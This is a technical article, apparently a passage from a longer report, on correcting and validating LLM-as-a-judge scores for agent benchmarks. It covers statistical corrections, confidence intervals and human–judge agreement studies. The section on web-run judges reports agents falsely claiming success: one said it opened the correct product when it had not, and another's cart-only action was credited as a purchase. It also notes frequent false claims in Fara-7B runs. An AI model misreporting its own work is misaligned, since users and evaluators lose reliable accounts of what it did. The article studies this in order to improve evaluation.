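Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the rates from DynamicMCPBench, an observed pass rate of 40% is corrected to (0.40 + 0.899 − 1) / (0.680 + 0.899 − 1), or about 52%. Of all runs, the grader correctly passed about 35%, wrongly passed 5%, and wrongly failed another 17%.

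The denominator is also the factor by which the grader shrinks differences between agents. Here it is 0.58, so a true lead of ten points would appear as about six.

The correction applies only to the kind of result that people checked, so error rates for single runs shouldn't be used to correct a score that requires three successes in a row. If errors were independent, a grader that credits 68% of successful runs would credit three successful runs in a row only 31% of the time.

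### When error rates differ between agents

The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same for the agent being scored as for the agents in the human study. This may not hold for DynamicMCPBench, because the study covered only one model and replay can penalize agents that take unrecorded routes. If another agent works more like the recorded runs, the grader might credit 80% of its good runs instead of 68%. An observed rate of 40% would then correspond to a true rate of 43%, not 52%.

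Hammer 2.1, a small model in the same benchmark, passed 10.1% of single attempts. The formula corrects this to almost exactly zero, which would mean that all its passes were false. More likely, the grader's false-pass rate was lower for this model than for the one in the study. A corrected rate near or below zero suggests that the error rates may not carry over to the model being graded.

A judge's error rate can vary widely even within one type of task. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), one judge's false-alarm rate on clinical notes ranged from 30% to 71%, depending on which of three AI products wrote the notes.

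Using the same correction for two models can even reverse their order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction increased that false gap to 33 points.

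Grading some runs from each agent by hand is safer. A method called PPI++ then adjusts the human pass rate on those runs by using the difference between the grader's pass rate on all runs and its pass rate on the hand-graded ones. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead at 14.9 points.

### How many runs people need to grade

Agreement measured on a small sample is uncertain. If a grader agrees with people on 27 of 30 runs, raw agreement is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 97%. With 270 agreements out of 300, the interval narrows to about 86% to 93%. These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual plus-or-minus formula when samples are small or proportions are close to 0 or 1.

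Even perfect agreement on a small sample leaves the true agreement rate uncertain. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* reports 18 agreements out of 18 for one label, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 81.5% to 100%.

The error rates are even less certain than the overall agreement, because each uses only part of the sample. If human graders marked 10 of the 30 runs as failures and the grader marked 9 of those as failures too, its specificity is 90%, with an interval of about 60% to 98%.

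Uncertainty in the error rates carries over to the corrected pass rate. If the observed 40% comes from 750 runs, its margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected 52% has a margin of about 7.5 points, even with 975 human verdicts.

With fewer human grades, correcting the grader can be less precise than ignoring it. Suppose a builder has 750 runs from an agent with a true pass rate of 52%, a grader with DynamicMCPBench's error rates, and enough money for people to grade 100 of the runs. The approximate margins are:

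| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human pass rate on the 100 runs, without the grader | ±10 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±15 points |
| PPI++ | ±8 points |

Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human grading alone. If the automatic grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even with unlimited automatic grading and a true pass rate of 50%, where the correction helps most. Unlike PPI++, the correction still works when the human-graded sample has a different pass rate from the runs being scored, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both.

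These calculations treat each verdict as independent, but several runs of one task, or several verdicts on one run, provide less information than the same number of separate tasks. Wang, Gu and colleagues accounted for this by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, with all their runs, and measuring how much the results varied.

### What to report about the grader

The table of four counts is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate every statistic for pass-or-fail verdicts from it. The report should also state the grader's sensitivity and specificity with their intervals. For DynamicMCPBench, sensitivity is 68% (64% to 71%) and specificity is 90% (86% to 93%). The report should note that these intervals are somewhat too narrow because some results had several verdicts.

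Readers also need to know which agents and tasks the human study covered, how the builder chose the runs, how many people graded each one, how often they agreed, what they could see, and whether they knew the grader's verdict. If the published pass rate is corrected, the raw rate should appear beside it, with the correction method and the source of the error rates. Fiedler recommends stating whether the same correction was applied to all the compared models and, if so, how much the judge's error rates differ between them.

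Finally, the report should give the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings, because changing the model alone can make a lenient judge strict. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's grader, the false-pass rate on one set of runs fell from 45% to 10%, while the false-fail rate rose from 24% to 44%. After any such change, the builder should run the new judge on the runs people have already graded and publish the new error rates. This requires no further human grading if the saved evidence is still available.

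## How well LLM judges agree with people

LLM judges sometimes agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other, mainly on narrow questions with good evidence. They do worse when they must give one verdict on a whole run, and their errors can be mostly false passes or mostly false fails. Most of this evidence comes from studies discussed earlier, but two studies are new here. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 LLM judges with experts on web agents' runs. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on long research reports.

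| Study | What people and judge graded | Sample | Judge model | Human–human agreement | Human–judge agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Results, against a fresh reference | 30 tasks, six agents | GPT-4.1 | – | Weighted κ above 0.85 |
| Yin and colleagues | Trajectories | 30 tasks, six agents | GPT-4.1 | – | Weighted κ above 0.78 |
| Huang and colleagues | Whether a cited page supports a claim | 90 claims | GPT-5.4 | Weighted κ 0.810 | Weighted κ 0.709 |
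| Huang and colleagues | Quality, from 1 to 5 | 72 components | GPT-5.4 | Weighted κ 0.642 | Weighted κ 0.628 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Rubric criteria, two levels | 303 reports | Three models | 12–17 points above the judges | Macro-F1 0.72–0.76 |
| Dücker and colleagues | Rubric criteria, two levels | 2,464 criteria | Gemini 3 Flash | κ 0.82 | κ 0.79 (calculated) |
| Lù and colleagues | Success of a web run | 1,302 runs | Several models | 89.3% raw | Precision up to 69.8% |
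| Rosset and colleagues | Success of a web run | 106 runs | GPT-5.2 | κ 0.57 | κ 0.39 |

The last column can't rank the judges, because the statistics measure different things. Suppose people give 15 runs a 5 and another 15 runs a 1. A judge gives the same scores, except that it marks five of the 5s as 4s. Those 30 pairs of scores produce all of these figures:

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 83% |
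| Cohen's κ | 0.71 |
| Weighted κ, penalty equal to the difference | 0.92 |
| Weighted κ, penalty equal to the squared difference | 0.98 |
| Precision (share of the judge's passes that people also pass), if only a 5 is a pass | 100% |
| Success rate, if only a 5 is a pass | 33%, against 50% from people |

Even the weighted κ values in the first table aren't comparable, because Yin and colleagues squared the differences and Huang and colleagues didn't. Comparing a judge with the people in the same study is safer.

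### Judges with a reference

For LiveMCP-101, Yin and colleagues had experts blindly grade ten easy, ten medium and ten hard tasks for each of six models, using the same prompts as the judge. Agreement was lower on trajectories than on results, probably because a judge can check a result against the reference fact by fact, while several trajectories may reach it equally well. Yin and colleagues attribute the high agreement to the tasks' objective answers, which leave the judge little to do beyond allowing for differences in format.

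The experts applied the same instructions as the judge, so the study tests whether GPT-4.1 follows them as an expert would, not whether the references were right. Only a 5 counts as success, so reporting how often the judge and the experts disagreed about giving a 5 would be more useful here than a weighted κ.

### Judges with a rubric

EverydayBench uses GPT-5.4 to check sources and score quality, and Huang and colleagues compared its judgments with people's on both. For source checks, two annotators decided whether a page fully supported, partly supported or didn't support each claim. GPT-5.4 agreed with the annotators clearly less well than they agreed with each other (0.709 against 0.810). For quality scores from 16 tasks, it agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.628 against 0.642).

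The judge agreed with people less on quality, and it came close to the human level there only because people also agreed less with each other, so this doesn't show that the judge is better at scoring quality. The annotators also saw the same findings from the code and page checks as the judge, so an error in those findings could have misled all of them.

In the test with a second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge's average agreement with people was 0.68 on source checks and 0.66 on quality, while people's agreement with each other was 0.89 and 0.57. The figures for agreement between people differed by 0.07 to 0.08 between the two tests, so a difference of a few hundredths means little. In both tests, though, the judge agreed with people on source checks much less than people agreed with each other.

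Sharma and colleagues had nine experts grade reports by three research agents, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Macro-F1 between the experts and the LLM judges was only 0.53 to 0.57 with all three levels. When the team counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", macro-F1 was 0.72 to 0.76.

Part of that gain of about 20 points comes from having fewer levels to choose from. Random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.50 with two equally common levels and 0.33 with three. Some of the gain is probably a real improvement in agreement, because "partially" is the level most open to interpretation. But the two-level score treats a half-finished item as a complete failure, which lowers the score of Gemini's research agent from 67.7% to 61.5%.

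The rubric judge in the OS-RecoveryEval benchmark agreed with people on 90.5% of 4,390 decisions. An agreement rate like this is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the decisions were passes.

### False passes and false fails on rubrics

In November 2026, Dücker and colleagues published what they call the first systematic study of graders for rubric-based agent tasks. For the banking tasks, a senior reviewer checked two bankers' verdicts and settled the final labels. The team also built a grader called Gandalf, an agent that opens the finished files and decides what to check. They compared Gandalf with existing graders on the banking tasks and on 24 personal-assistant tasks, such as managing a calendar or contacting people.

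The error rates below are calculated from their published counts, and all use Gemini 3 Flash as the judge model. False passes are shown as a share of the criteria that people judged unmet, and false fails as a share of those they judged met.

| Grader | Banking: false passes | Banking: false fails | Assistant: false passes | Assistant: false fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 14% | 7% | 6% | 4% |
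| Archipelago, which reads text extracted from changed files | 12% | 10% | 3% | 50% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, which inspects files in a fixed series of steps | 36% | 10% | 21% | 19% |

Archipelago was nearly as accurate as Gandalf on the banking tasks, but on the assistant tasks it wrongly marked as failed half of the criteria the agent had met. Testing it only on banking would not have revealed this problem.

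Gandalf's false passes and false fails on the banking tasks almost cancelled out, so it marked 66.4% of criteria as met, close to the 66.3% that people marked. This balance depended on the judge model. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1 Sol lowered false passes from 14% to 3% but raised false fails from 7% to 16%. The F1 score for unmet criteria hardly changed (from 0.864 to 0.849), but the share of criteria marked as met fell to 56%, a drop of about ten points for the same work.

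The agreement figures come from only 24 tasks per area, each run once, and a single misunderstood spreadsheet can affect dozens of criteria.

### Judges of whole web runs

Judges had more trouble giving a single verdict on a whole run, at least in 2025. Lù and colleagues collected runs by four models on five web benchmarks, and experts marked each run as a success or a failure. Every judge had a precision below 70%, meaning that the experts had marked more than 30% of the runs it passed as failures. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, passed 83% of the runs that the experts marked as successes.

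Some of these judges accepted the agent's own account of its work. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had higher precision, at 83.8%, but passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts passed. One check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

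These errors affected the ranking as well as the scores. On WebArena, a set of tasks on private copies of websites, the experts put the GPT-4o agent nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but both automatic methods reversed the order:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |

The judge models in that study are now old, so its 70% ceiling is out of date. Any new judge is still worth testing for the tendency to accept an agent's own account of what it did.

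### The Universal Verifier and two older graders

Rosset and colleagues later compared their Universal Verifier with two established graders. WebVoyager's grader receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not its full list of actions. WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, receives the actions and a selection of relevant screenshots, but not the final answer. All the runs came from the small agent Fara-7B.

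| Grader and model | WebTailBench, 140 runs: κ | False passes | False fails | Online-Mind2Web, 106 runs: κ | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
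| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier had the highest κ and the fewest false passes on both sets, even when all three graders used GPT-5.2. But it failed nearly a third of the runs that people passed.

The size of the Universal Verifier's lead is less certain. The team developed the verifier on the 140 WebTailBench runs, so its result there is optimistic. The human labels for the other 106 runs probably weren't independent of the verifier. The error rates and accuracy in the comparison imply that people passed about one run in six, which matches the rate after they had seen the verifier's verdicts. When they graded blind, they passed more than one in four. If the comparison used the later verdicts, all three graders were measured against labels that the verifier had influenced.

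Against the blind labels, the verifier's κ on outcomes was 0.39, with 5% false passes and 62% false fails. People agreed with each other more (κ = 0.57), so the verifier didn't match the human level that the team reports. Some of the false fails were probably human mistakes, which the annotators corrected on their second look. The rate of false passes is low with either set of labels. On process scores, the verifier's κ against the blind labels was 0.43, within the human range of 0.36 to 0.45.

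WebVoyager's grader did much better in its creators' test, with a κ of 0.70 on 300 tasks, but that test used a different model and different agents. Fara-7B may be especially hard for it to grade, because the Universal Verifier's error reports list about one unsupported or false claim per Fara-7B run, roughly twice the rate for GPT-5. A grader that relies on the agent's final answer will tend to pass such runs.

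### When the human labels are wrong

The people in these studies make mistakes too. An expert on the Universal Verifier team reviewed 30 runs that the annotators in Lù and colleagues' study had marked as successes, and considered 8 of them failures. In one of the 8, the agent had to open an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but chose one with a phone screenshot.

Eight out of 30 is 27%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 44%. A single expert made these judgments using the Universal Verifier team's own guidelines, so some of the eight disagreements may come from different definitions of success. The expert also reviewed only runs that the annotators had marked as successes. A similar review of the failures might have found good runs that the annotators had rejected.

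If the eight are real errors, they don't account for the judges' errors in the 2025 study. A judge that passed the phone screenshot run was marked correct because it agreed with the annotator, so correcting the label would lower its precision. The correction would improve the score of a stricter judge that failed the same run. Wrong human labels can therefore change which judge looks best, so a builder should have someone review a sample of the cases where judge and humans agree, as well as those where they differ.

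### Agreement between judges

Comparing LLM judges with each other is much cheaper than hiring experts. In MCP-Atlas, Bandi and colleagues graded the same answers with three judges, and the choice of judge moved a model's score by 2.1 to 4.6 points. That was enough to change the order near the top, where some models are only a point or two apart. The choice of judge mattered less in LiveMCP-101.

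Graders that use different methods can disagree much more. Rosset and colleagues regraded runs from three benchmarks and found a κ of only 0.27 to 0.49 between each benchmark's own grader and the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts. On WebVoyager, GPT-5 succeeded on 90.6% of tasks according to the benchmark's grader and 71.0% according to the verifier.

When two graders disagree about a run, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose that three judges each give the wrong verdict on 10% of runs. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8% of runs (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all the errors come from the same outdated claims, the judges are wrong on the same runs, so they agree perfectly and the vote is still wrong on 10%.

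LLM judges on the same benchmark share the reference, the prompt and the evidence, and they may share tendencies from similar training data. Their agreement is good evidence that the score doesn't depend much on which model is the judge. A person has to check the facts against another source to find errors in what the judges share.

### What seems to raise agreement

A current reference answer should help LLM judges agree with people, because the judge can compare answers instead of assessing quality. The high agreement on LiveMCP-101 is consistent with this, but that study also differs from the others in its tasks and its agreement statistic. In a closer comparison, using the banking rubrics, Gandalf was wrong on 4.8% of the criteria about whether a stated value was correct and 16.1% of those about visual presentation. Many of the banking criteria include the expected figure, so they work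 as small references.

Those figures also suggest that a yes-or-no format isn't enough by itself, since both kinds of criteria used it. Wording also affects agreement. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to a criterion raised two-level agreement by 1 to 3 points. When a language model rewrote the criteria with more qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56. They suspect the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning or emphasis. A builder who uses a model to revise a rubric should test the new version against human grades before adopting it.

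Better evidence helps a grader if it is relevant to the criterion being graded. AutoRubric, another grader that Dücker and colleagues tested, reads only the trajectory. It was wrong on 11.1% of the banking criteria, compared with 10.3% for Archipelago with its extracted file contents. On the assistant tasks, AutoRubric was wrong on 7.6% and Archipelago on 21.8%. Those tasks often depend on whether the agent sent a message or created an event, which the trajectory records but a snapshot of files may miss.

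Giving a judge more evidence doesn't always improve its grading. In tests by Lù and colleagues, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page, and 62.1% when it also received a text description of the page's structure. Gandalf didn't measurably improve when it had tools for looking up market data, probably because the agents had already saved the data they used to the files it inspected.

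Newer models helped up to a point. With the rubrics held fixed, Rosset and colleagues changed only the model that did the scoring:

| Scoring model | κ on outcomes | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 34% | 14% |
| o3 | 0.72 | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 3% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.74 | 12% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 3% | 26% |

All the later models clearly beat GPT-4o, but scores did not improve steadily after o3. The differences among the later models may be partly noise, because repeated runs of the full verifier with identical prompts gave κ values from 0.64 to 0.71. The balance of errors did change, as GPT-5.2 passed none of the runs that people failed, while GPT-5.1 passed 12% of them but rejected only half as many good runs as GPT-5.2. Newer models were not always better in the banking study either, where GPT-5.4 scored higher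 than the newer GPT-6.1 Sol.

There is a strong case for replacing a very old judge and for giving a judge evidence that fits the question. The evidence for two-level criteria is weaker because the statistic changed. A reference probably helps most with facts, provided somebody has checked it.

### Agreement after the data has changed

None of the human–judge figures in the first table compares agreement before and after the data drifted. Huang and colleagues came closest with their delayed gradings of EverydayBench runs, but they report no new human grades for the later dates. Scores could have fallen because the judge correctly detected changed prices, because it had trouble with redesigned pages, or both.

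Changes in real-world data can make a judge less accurate even if the judge works as before. Suppose an agent is right on 60% of tasks, and a judge with current references passes 95% of its good runs and fails 85% of its bad ones. The judge then agrees with careful people on 91% of runs. If a fifth of the references go out of date and the judge fails every run on those tasks, agreement on them falls to 40%. Overall agreement becomes 0.8 × 91% + 0.2 × 40%, or about 81%. Comparing the judge with people who see only the outdated references would miss this drop.

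A builder can test this by saving all the evidence on the day of the run and having people and the judge grade the agent's work promptly. A month later, the judge grades the same work again using its usual source, either the stored reference or the live pages. People then grade it twice, once from the saved evidence and once from current data. If the benchmark is meant to measure whether the agent was right at the time, the judge's later verdicts should match the grades from the saved evidence. If it is meant to measure whether the work is still useful, as EverydayBench is, the verdicts should match the grades from current data.
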